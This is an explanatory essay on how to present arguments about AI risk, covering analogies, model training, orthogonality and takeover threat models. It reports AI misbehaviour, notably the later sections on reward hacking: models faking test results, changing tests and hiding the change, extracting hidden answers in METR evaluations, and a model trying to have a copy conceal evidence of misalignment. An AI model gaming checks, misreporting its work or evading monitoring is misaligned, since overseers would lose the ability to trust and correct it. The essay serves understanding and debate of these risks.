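Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's comment, also sets the machine's mind aside, and concludes that the AI hardly matters. He imagines cheap drones that fly around killing people. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them, and in the other an AI system does. The victims are equally dead, so Lanier, a computer scientist, wants society to control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. This is sensible advice about drones. It works less well for a dam, which isn't a weapon and which people have good reasons to build. Torres lists laboratory equipment, satellites and the global economy among the things a superintelligence might act through, and no one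 can keep all of those under lock and key. (How it might gain the use of them is a matter for the section on power.)

### Where the ants mislead

The biggest fault in Hawking's comparison is that the ants didn't build the engineers, whereas people choose what an AI system learns from, test it, and decide whether to release it. Hawking warned that we are in trouble *if* a superintelligence's goals aren't aligned with ours. His comparison illustrates what might happen in that case but gives no reason to expect it. An explainer who relies on the comparison alone has therefore assumed the part that many sceptics dispute. The next section explains how a system's goals could come to differ from its makers' intentions.

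The comparison also leaves out what the weaker party might do for itself. People, unlike ants, can complain, sue or offer something in return. The section on gorillas covers how much this would help against a far more capable party.

Other critics have doubted that anyone could build such a system. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, from 2017, retells the dam story and then quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who likened the fear of superintelligence to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were around the corner. Brooks is disputing the premise about capability, so an explainer can't answer him with another analogy about harm without malice.

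A newer objection is that AI systems, unlike the engineer in the ant analogy, have learned from the beings they might harm. Today's chatbots have learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about what people value and consider wrong, and they can explain why nobody should flood an inhabited valley.

Melanie Mitchell (2019), a professor of computer science, made a related objection before those chatbots existed. She complained that people were speculating about an AI that was superintelligent yet "strangely mechanical". Later, in a public debate on AI risk, she discussed a story about a system that is told to fix climate change and eliminates humanity as the source of the emissions. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* reports that she called this a fallacy, because a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they had made the request.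 In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she went further, saying she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the value that killing everyone is wrong.

Mitchell is surely right that a superintelligence would understand the request, and explainers should stop telling the climate story as if the machine had misunderstood it. But knowing what people value is different from acting on it. The marketing department of a tobacco company knows that its customers don't want to get lung cancer. Given a complete file on ants, the software in the dam example would predict the effects of the flood more accurately, but it would still assign the anthill a value of half a unit and flood it.

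Whether the machine would care is harder to settle. In her Quanta Magazine column *What does it mean to align AI with human values*, Mitchell objects to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent with no goals or values of its own and wait for people to insert some. She may be right about that too, but a system's own values are reassuring only if they resemble ours. Not all sceptics agree with her. Steven Pinker, in a passage that Torres quotes, mocks the fear of AI takeover partly because he thinks goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". If Pinker is right, nobody can assume that a machine will have good values because it is intelligent.

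Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice". He couldn't tell whether he agreed with the rest of that step in Yudkowsky's argument, because he found it too full of jargon, such as "consequentialist means-end reasoning" and "moral internalism". Explanations for non-specialists may be clearer without such terms.

The distinction between knowing and acting shows only that a system *could* know human values and disregard them, not that this is likely. Developers also train their systems to behave well, and a system might learn to act on human values as well as describe them. The ants had no such influence over the engineers. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* treats Mitchell's point as a crux of the disagreement over AI risk, and it seems to be one. A listener who expects training to instil the values as well as the knowledge has understood the argument and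 is rejecting its third premise.

### "Wants", "decides" and other humanlike words

Explaining any of this without verbs such as "wants" and "decides" is very hard. These verbs do little harm if the explainer says once what they mean. "The system wants more electricity" can mean that it picks actions that increase the supply, and switches to others if those stop working. "It decided to flood the valley" can mean that the plan with the flood got the highest score.

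An explanation should leave out emotional words like "hates", "greedy" and "resents", because they can't be restated as descriptions of what the system does. "It doesn't care about us" is accurate but sounds like a cold person, and "its score doesn't depend on what happens to us" is duller but clearer. "It would see us as ants" is worse because it replaces malice with contempt, and the argument depends on neither. Going too far the other way and calling AI "just a program" may lead people to picture a fixed script that can do only what its programmers wrote.

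Critics of humanlike language worry that it gives the public an inflated idea of what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes what readers think. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific and gave each person seven or eight pages of articles on either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems. The articles on each topic came in a humanlike version and a plain one. For instance, the humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained explicit warnings about AI, so that the researchers could check whether one sitting could change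 anybody's mind.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 of 900 responses, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

The wording made no substantial difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, including loss of control, and pointed weakly to an effect on the measure of whether AI will match human teachers.

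Readers of the Doomsday packet, by contrast, came away with a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. They also seemed to use slightly more humanlike language afterwards when describing a chatbot conversation, though the data fitted an increase only about 2.7 times better than no change. But there was no clear evidence that even this packet shifted views about losing control. The questions about control may have been poor at detecting a change, in which case the finding that wording didn't affect the answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

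Hou and colleagues tested American readers in a single session, and they point out that years of exposure could have effects that an hour doesn't. Both their humanlike and plain articles were neutral explanations of how a technology works, so the experiment leaves open whether listeners understand the danger differently when they hear "the AI wants to flood the valley" instead of "the plan with the highest score floods the valley". An explainer can check by asking the listener why the valley was flooded. If the listener answers that the machine wanted to hurt the people who lived there, the explanation needs revising.

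## Explaining why a system's goals may differ from what its makers wanted

A computer follows its program exactly, and in that sense the doubters in Rethink Priorities' survey who thought that AI does only what people program it to do are right. But the program behind a chatbot consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding a very long list of numbers. The chatbot's output depends on those numbers, which no programmer chose.

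In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright, like most people in AI at the time, similarly assumed that a machine could use words skilfully only if somebody had built their meanings into it (Wright, 2026). Today's large language models start training with nothing resembling a dictionary, and they learn to use words anyway. A listener who knows this will find it less odd that a system's makers don't build in its goals either.

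### How developers train a model

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and the blog post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, from Cold Takes, both explain training without mathematics. Put together, and with an invented example, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developers set up a model containing billions of numbers, called weights, with random values. At this stage it produces gibberish.
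2. A training program gives the model a piece of text with the next word hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" one chance in 50,000.
3. The program works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "Paris" more probable. It then moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction. The name for this procedure is gradient descent.
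4. The program repeats this billions of times with other text, until the model predicts well.
5. The model then answers questions or attempts tasks. People or automatic tests score the results, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers have a great deal of influence over a model because they choose the text, tasks and scores used to train it, but they do not write goals directly into it. They also describe in writing, sometimes at length, how they want the model to behave, but such a document affects behaviour only through training or as more text for the model to respond to.

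This is also why experts can seem to contradict each other about whether anyone understands AI. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of the book that AI Frontiers summarises, points out that the code engineers write and can read is what adjusts the weights. Experts who say that scientists understand AI because they built it are right about that code, while those who say that nobody understands it are talking about the weights.

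People often sum this up by saying that models are "grown, not made". In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott warns that the metaphor has both strengths and weaknesses, and that researchers do know some things about how these models work. The metaphor misleads listeners if they conclude that developers just wait to see what comes up. Developers have some control over the result even though they don't design every detail, just as farmers who plant wheat get wheat without designing its cells.

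A system's goals may differ from what its developers wanted because they asked for the wrong thing, or because they asked for the right thing and the system learned something else. Explainers should distinguish these two causes. A listener who has heard only about badly worded requests will suggest wording them better, which doesn't help when the system has learned something other than what was requested.

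### When the stated goal is wrong

King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and the god Dionysus grants the wish. When Midas picks up a piece of bread, it turns to gold and he cannot eat it. Dionysus has done exactly what Midas asked, but Midas did not say that his food should stay edible, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

Midas was greedy, so listeners may take the story as a warning about greed. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, uses an example without that drawback in Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse is a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The request is sensible, but the broom floods the workshop. Soares says the broom hasn't rebelled, since overflowing the room is an excellent way to be extra sure that the cauldron is full.

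For example, suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and that after ten buckets there is a 99 per cent chance that it is full. One more bucket would raise the chance to 99.5 per cent, and the expected score from 0.99 to 0.995. Wet floors don't affect the score, so the plan with another bucket always has a higher expected score.

Bostrom's paperclip example is the most famous of these stories and the one that people most often misunderstand. He imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclips. Bostrom chose paperclips because nobody cares about them, to show that a harmless-sounding goal can be disastrous if nothing limits it. Some listeners take the story as a prediction instead and reasonably find it silly. Asking for only a hundred paperclips may not be enough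 to prevent the disaster. The broom's cauldron has a limit too, but the broom can always become a little more certain that it has reached it. Letting the broom stop at 99 per cent certainty would fix that one omission in that one objective, but the developers would still have to think of the others.

Russell argues that the technical tradition behind AI gives little help with choosing the right objective. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he traces the habit of taking objectives as given back to Aristotle, who wrote that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Control engineers start from a cost to minimise and statisticians from a measure of error. Their methods are very good at pursuing an objective but include no check on whether it was the right one.

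All three stories are dated in that something takes a command literally. A present-day chatbot copes well with vague requests, and would know that someone who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flood. But the scores in step 5 are still applied literally. If a programmer trains a model to write software by rewarding it whenever the software passes some tests, the training favours any software that passes, including software that detects the tests and fakes the right answers. Faking the answers is an example of *reward hacking*, the researchers' term for scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stood for.

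Human judges can cause the same problem. Cold Takes describes a developer who asks a model questions and rewards the answers that seem right to him. If he asks 100 questions and is mistaken about five of them, a model that always answers truthfully gets 95 rewards and a model that always says what he believes gets 100, so his scores favour the second model even though he wanted honesty.

### When the system learns a different goal

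Now suppose the developer is right about all 100 questions. The truthful model and the one that says what he believes both get full marks, so he can't tell them apart by their scores. Which one he ends up with depends on details of the training that he didn't choose and may not be able to see. He will find out when somebody asks the model a question he would have got wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this problem central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explain it by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants. People who enjoyed sweet food ate more fruit and honey, got more energy and had more surviving children, so a taste for sweetness spread. For a very long time, eating sweet food meant getting energy. Then chemists invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy, and people happily put it in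 their coffee. Contraception separated sex from reproduction in the same way.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page from the book's website, uses squirrels to explain why evolution didn't simply produce creatures that want descendants. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring would need a brain that understood winter. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved such a brain, so the ones that survived were those with an urge to bury nuts. The page argues that gradient descent also keeps whatever improves the score soonest. For example, users tended to reward chatbots for praising them, and the page says this gave the chatbots something like an impulse to flatter, which continues even when the user is losing touch with reality.

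The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the argument in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* On this argument, you can infer little from what a mind was selected or trained on about what it will want outside those conditions, so nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful. In an example from AI Frontiers, a system trained to get expressions of approval from people might, with more control over its surroundings, find that drugging them works best.

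Listeners often object that plenty of people do want children, so evolution didn't fail completely. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, replies that sperm banks have to pay donors, although a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay to donate. It also imagines a treatment that would replace the DNA in children's cells with something else and make them immune to all illness. It predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would show that they care about their children and not about their genes. This is probably right about parents, but a listener can still say that the children are doing well, and that an AI that cared about people as much as parents care about children would be good news. The website answers that "friendliness" in an AI might have as little to do with what we mean by the word as a child without DNA has to do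 with genetic success.

### Whether evolution is a good model of training

Much of the criticism of the book concerns this comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) points out how indirectly evolution works. An animal learns through a huge number of small steps during its life, and that learning disappears when it dies. Evolution only slightly changes which inherited traits are common in the next generation. Developers, by contrast, adjust the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and the adjustments last. Pope was arguing about sudden jumps in capability, but this difference matters for goals too.

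In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope also answers the version of the sweet-taste example that uses ice cream. Ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not select against liking it. But developers who see a model doing something they dislike can train it not to.

Developers can correct unwanted behaviour only if they notice it. Cold Takes imagines a web-browsing assistant told to buy a great television at a great price. If it lies to sellers, the company training it will probably notice and penalise it. But the company can penalise only the lies it detects, so the training may also favour lies that are harder to detect. How serious this problem is depends on how good developers are at noticing such behaviour, which can't be inferred from the comparison with evolution.

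*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes replacing the analogy of natural selection with selective breeding, which is closer to what developers do. A dog breeder has a purpose in mind, looks at each litter and changes course when the puppies turn out wrong. This analogy is better for most listeners, and more hopeful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that if careful people bred intelligent creatures for friendliness, the method might keep working until the creatures were far more capable than present-day humans. However, breeders who wanted dogs with appealing faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they meant no harm and were watching the results throughout.

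*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a more general complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong and that their arguments "aren't rooted in evidence". The essay is by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in Yudkowsky and Soares being wrong, but other critics have said something similar. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the analogy with evolution may have been useful before anyone had trained a capable AI system, but that researchers can now observe directly how trained systems behave in new situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than the analogy.

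Evolution shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce creatures that want another. But it is only one case, and it can't show how often this happens when somebody is supervising. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one unlike anything in biology, is likely to run into complications. That may be true, but it is the conclusion the comparison with evolution was supposed to support, so it can't be used to defend the comparison.

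### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Some people accept everything so far about present systems and still expect the problem to disappear as AI improves. A superintelligence, they think, would see that paperclips are pointless and do something better. The *orthogonality thesis* is a reply to this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it with some caveats: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two directions on a map that a person can travel in independently.)

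*Orthogonality*, also on the book's website, gives an argument for the thesis that works well with non-specialists. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can apply any amount of ingenuity to making them, and won't stop just because cubes are boring. A system could have all that ingenuity and make cubes for no further reason.

The thesis is only that such a system is possible, not that bad goals are likely. According to the website, it also doesn't tell us how easy or hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. Similarly, knowing that good drivers can drive to almost any town doesn't tell you how many of them are going to Lisbon. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had established the much stronger claim that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice. Explainers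 can easily make this mistake. The reasons for expecting a mismatch have to come from how training works, as in the examples above.

Pinker, who holds that goals are separate from intelligence (see the previous section), accepts the modest claim. In the podcast with Russell, he cites David Hume's view that reason can't supply its own goals, then offers a reason for hope. Once your interests depend on how others treat you, you have to persuade them, and you can't do that by saying that only your own interests count. This explains well why people who need each other develop fair rules. It is less reassuring about a system that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, which is the situation in the premise about power.

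### Whether a clever system would know what we meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has raised a related objection. He argues that a system that understands concepts and their nuances would realise that its goal might not match what its makers intended, and that it wouldn't deserve to be called superintelligent if it didn't. Pinker made a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he mocked the idea that an AI brilliant enough to take over the world would be foolish enough to wreck it through elementary misunderstandings.

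The previous section covered Mitchell's version of this objection and the reply that understanding what people value is different from acting on it. Loosemore's version adds that the system would understand that its own goal was a *mistake*. But people can understand their taste for sugar in the same way. It spread because it led our ancestors to energy, and knowing this doesn't make people give up sweetener.

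Another reply used to be that developers would have to set a system's goals while it was still too simple to understand them, and that by the time it understood, it might be too powerful to correct. Language models have weakened this reply a great deal, because they learn what people value while their makers can still retrain them. Pope argues that this makes them unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could connect to their behaviour. If a model already has a concept of what people value, training may only have to connect that concept to its behaviour.

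Whether training makes that connection reliably is a separate question. Soares told the magazine Persuasion about users who asked an AI to solve a programming problem and found that it had changed the tests instead. When they complained, it admitted the mistake, then changed the tests again and hid the change. These are users' anecdotes, and a sceptic can point to all the ordinary requests that the same models carry out as intended. But the anecdotes do show that a model can, in some sense, know what users want without doing it.

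The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a logical version of this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their reading, the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reconsider what one is doing. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A system with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to take control, and a system with general intelligence might reconsider its goals. If so, the two claims don't combine into a valid argument.

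One answer is that a system could reconsider its goals and keep them. Russell points out in the podcast that a system which changes its objectives can expect to fail at its current ones, so it is hard to see why it would change them. He calls this a philosophical puzzle, because people's preferences do change as they grow up. Another answer is to use the instrumental sense throughout. The premise about power then needs only systems that are extremely good at the tasks that bring power, which Bales and colleagues called "supercapability". That makes the argument valid. But a listener may still doubt that a system could outmanoeuvre everyone on Earth without being able to question its own purposes, and this is a real gap between the third and fourth premises.

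### Whether future AI will have goals at all

More than a third of the experts in Field's survey expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. If they are right, most of this section describes systems that nobody will build. They have a good case, because companies want products that do what the customer asked and then stop. A drug company can use one system to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a person to decide what to test, and neither system needs goals of its own. An assistant with plans of its own would be defective. As the first section mentioned, Drexler holds an expert version of this view, that very capable AI needs no such goals.

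The usual reply is that customers also want to hand over whole jobs. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, observes that to answer a question, a chatbot may already have to plan research, carry it out, deal with errors and write up the results. The reviewer asked one to modify a computer game, and it did so without a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from a security test, which AI Frontiers retells. OpenAI's o1 model had to break into some servers to retrieve files, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found another way in and started the server itself.

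These systems are agents in the minimal sense given in the first section, but they work toward the task at hand. A system that works on modifying a computer game and then stops is very different from one that has an aim for the future of the world. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes this distinction in response to the book. It agrees that strange motives would be a serious problem in a system that pursues long-term results as hard as it can, but says that developers don't need to build such systems. This is a better objection than "AI is just a tool", and explainers should offer it to listeners who have used an AI agent and still aren't worried. It remains uncertain whether companies will avoid long-term goals when such goals are profitable.

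### Measurements of reward hacking

Developers and outside testers now find reward hacking often enough to measure how common it is. In 2025 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported its results for OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On one set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent). On a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the code that calculated its score, it cheated in 39 of 128 (30 per cent). A figure for how often a model cheats therefore means little without a description of the test.

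In June 2026, cheating prevented METR (2026) from measuring the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

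The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, so the 270 hours can't be taken as a sign of astonishing ability, nor the 11.3 hours as the true figure. Based on other evidence, METR thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

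This is evidence that a leading developer can train a very capable model and still get behaviour it didn't want, which supports the premise about mismatch. As the theory predicts, the model got a high score without doing the job. That counts against the view that such problems occur only in thought experiments.

It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will have lasting goals that conflict with human welfare. A model that cheats on a coding test may have no aim beyond the test. METR says that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat, so some cases may come partly from how the testers set the task. Similarly, when a student cheats in an exam, that is a good reason to distrust the marks but little evidence of a larger plan.

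The testers also caught the bad behaviour, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that it was so open, because that suggests OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

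A sceptic will notice that cheating now counts as a bad sign and that an absence of cheating might count as one too. Mechanize's founders made a similar complaint, which is fair if behaviour in tests is the only evidence available. METR thinks that tests before release can't settle whether a model has improved or has only become better at evading the monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

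## Comparing AI and people with people and gorillas

An AI system with the wrong goals is only a nuisance as long as people can overrule it. People who worry about AI often use a comparison with gorillas to explain why we might not be able to. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School retells it in the Taipei Times. About 10 million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and gorillas ended up on the margins.

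An adult gorilla is far stronger than a person, but its strength can't stop a government from licensing a mine in its forest. Mountain gorillas have increased in number in recent decades, largely because people pay rangers and vets to look after them. That recovery depended on human decisions as much as the earlier decline did. So what happens to gorillas is up to people, even when people wish them well. Russell makes the same point about chimpanzees, which he thinks survive "only because we deign to allow it".

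Gorillas still exist, so the comparison doesn't show that the weaker species dies out. Many retellings go from dependence to extinction without giving a reason, and several of the objections below are objections to that step.

### The second-species argument, step by step

AI Impacts sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
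2. So if another "species" appears with better abilities than humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will essentially be a species of this kind.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

The second step generalises from one case. The third needs the quotation marks around "species", because AI systems don't breed and have no obvious reason to take one another's side. People might even play them off against each other. In reply to a related argument, AI Impacts points out that companies are more competent than any individual, yet people mostly avoid being overpowered by them, partly because companies have to compete for customers. AI systems might have to compete for users too. (Companies do consist of people, though, who have to live in the same world as their customers.)

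In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the comparison with gorillas the "second species" argument and worries that its short version relies on vague concepts and intuitions. He therefore replaces it with four claims, which closely match the premises about capability, agency, mismatch and power. He argues only that there is a significant chance that all four will come true if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

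In Ngo's detailed version of the argument, the comparison with gorillas is relevant only to the claim about power. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* supports the other claims with points about machine learning, for example that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Carlsmith shortens the argument to one premise, that highly advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He admits that this is very far from airtight, but he often uses it when he has only two sentences. With a third, he may add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflict with human interests.

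That third sentence is worth including, because a more powerful species is dangerous to a weaker one only if their aims conflict. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) quotes a supporter of the argument who explains the conflict by supposing that both species want to be the dominant one, which only one of them can be. But people's dominance over gorillas is no evidence that AI systems would want to dominate.

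### Tigers and sparrows

The Future of Life Institute's list of myths has a shorter version of the comparison, which is that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. It is a good reply to someone who thinks that power requires physical strength. But a brilliant physicist with no equipment could not control a tiger from inside its enclosure. People control tigers with fences and tranquilliser darts, which no one person could have invented and made alone.

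Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows. Tired from building their nests, they imagine having an owl to help with the building, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. They decide to find an owl chick or egg and raise it. One sparrow asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl, and the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. A few sparrows stay behind to think about taming and find it difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

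The story of the sparrows and the owl is in one respect a better comparison than the gorillas, because the sparrows bring the danger on themselves and could still decide not to. But the story is frightening because listeners know that owls eat sparrows, so it assumes the mismatch between goals that the previous section had to argue for. If the story were about bees and a beekeeper instead, it would end with the bees well looked after.

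### Whether people owe their power to intelligence

The example of the physicist in the tiger's enclosure raises an objection that AI Impacts also lists. Human dominance may come less from individual brains than from people's ability to communicate and to store what they learn in culture and artefacts. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without threatening the gorillas' forests. People eventually built chainsaws because each generation kept what earlier ones had worked out and added to it. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies this idea to AI, points out that when individuals copy one another's behaviour, what they have learned doesn't die with them.

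If this is right, a system that is smarter than any one person isn't necessarily more powerful than humanity, because it would face the combined knowledge and institutions of about eight billion people. That is a serious problem for scenarios in which a single AI system takes over the world within days.

The usual reply is that AI systems may be better at culture too. A large language model is trained on much of what people have written. When a surgeon learns a new technique, others need months to learn it from her, but once an AI system has learned something, its developer can make as many copies of it as there are computers to run them. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AIs to be important in getting from human-level AI to superintelligence. Campanella thinks AI will eventually use human language and symbols to build its own culture.

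The argument therefore doesn't depend on I. J. Good's single ultraintelligent machine, but the objection does change the comparison. It has to be between all AI systems together and all people together, including people who have AI systems working for them. It then matters a great deal whether the AI systems would cooperate with one another or with us, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't help answer that.

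### Beetles and colonies

AI Impacts also points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, yet it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. A simple reply is that elephants can't use their intelligence to do much that would affect beetles, such as draining marshes or spraying crops. Power depends on the ability to make and carry out large plans, as Bales and colleagues argued about "supercapability", and elephants don't have much more of that ability than beetles do.

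A better version of the objection is that people do have that ability, yet beetles are still everywhere. Beetles do well because they are small, breed fast and can live on what people leave behind, and because hardly anyone wants to get rid of all of them. But there are hundreds of thousands of beetle species, and people can wipe out one of them by felling the only wood it lives in, without ever learning that it existed. Humanity is a single species that needs farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, so its position is closer to that of the beetle species with one wood than to that of beetles in general.

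Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objects to discussions in which more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. The beetle example supports this objection. Some species die out because of people and many don't, depending on what people want and how much space that takes.

The next objection is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today but don't wipe them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This is a sound argument against inevitable extinction. It is less reassuring about control, because some colonies waited centuries for independence and some colonised peoples did not survive that long.

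The colonies became independent partly because their people were just as intelligent as the colonisers. They also learned the colonisers' languages, studied their law and acquired their weapons, and some citizens of the empires came to agree that empire was wrong. Gorillas have had none of these advantages. People facing advanced AI would have some of them, since they could learn from AI systems and use them as tools, and AI trained on human writing might come to share human moral objections. But the colonies only had to catch up with other people, whereas if AI systems kept improving, the gap would widen while people were trying to close it.

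### Gorillas did not design humans

The biggest fault in the gorilla comparison, as in Hawking's comparison with ants, is that gorillas had no influence over what humans would be like. Carlsmith notes of a similar comparison, with aliens on their way to Earth, that "we get to build the aliens". If gorillas had had that much influence over early humans, they would presumably have bred them to care about gorillas.

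Campanella uses the same fact to warn that people risk producing their rivals "by design", whereas the ancestors of the gorillas produced theirs by accident. He also finds it encouraging, because AI is a product of human ingenuity and its future is therefore up to us.

Both readings are fair. Designing something gives you a chance to make it safe, and how good that chance is depends on the premises about mismatch and correction. A listener who points out that people design AI has found what the gorilla comparison leaves out, and the explainer should agree and go on to explain how training works.

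### Babies and their mothers

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming more powerful than people are.

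Hinton's example of a mother and baby is an exception to the idea that the more capable party always gets its way. A baby can get its exhausted mother out of bed at three in the morning because she cares about it. She cares partly because of instincts that evolution gave her. People would have to create the equivalent of that care in an AI system themselves, and they don't yet know how to do that reliably. Hinton would presumably agree, since he was proposing a goal for research.

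Babies also control very little. They can demand milk and company, but their mother decides which country they live in. A baby depends on its mother as gorillas depend on people, but with a much happier result, and the dependence ends when the baby grows up. If humanity came to depend on AI in this way and never outgrew it, that could count as a permanent loss of control, even if the AI were very kind. Some listeners will find that future acceptable, and the comparison doesn't show that they are wrong.

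### Why people don't trade with ants

Gorillas have little to offer the people who control their forests, apart from the pleasure of looking at them. People might have more to offer an AI system, so perhaps it would trade with them instead of pushing them aside. A common objection is that "we don't trade with ants", but the reason we don't, according to Grace (2023), undermines this objection.

Grace disagrees with the usual assumption that ants have nothing we want or that we could simply take it. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, or check for smoke inside walls. Nobody can get these services by force, because killing the ants wouldn't get the work done.

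Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip an animal carcass in weeks. If the animal weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the ants move about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could keep it clean for $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

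According to Grace, we don't make this deal because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides. If people could offer the ants in their kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, they wouldn't need to use poison.

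AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle to trade would disappear. But Grace points out that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She expects people to become less useful to AI systems than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. This may not happen until some time after the systems become powerful, and people may keep many niche uses until then. The comparison with ants is therefore not a good reason to think that trade is impossible, though trade may not last.

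### How trade can benefit both sides

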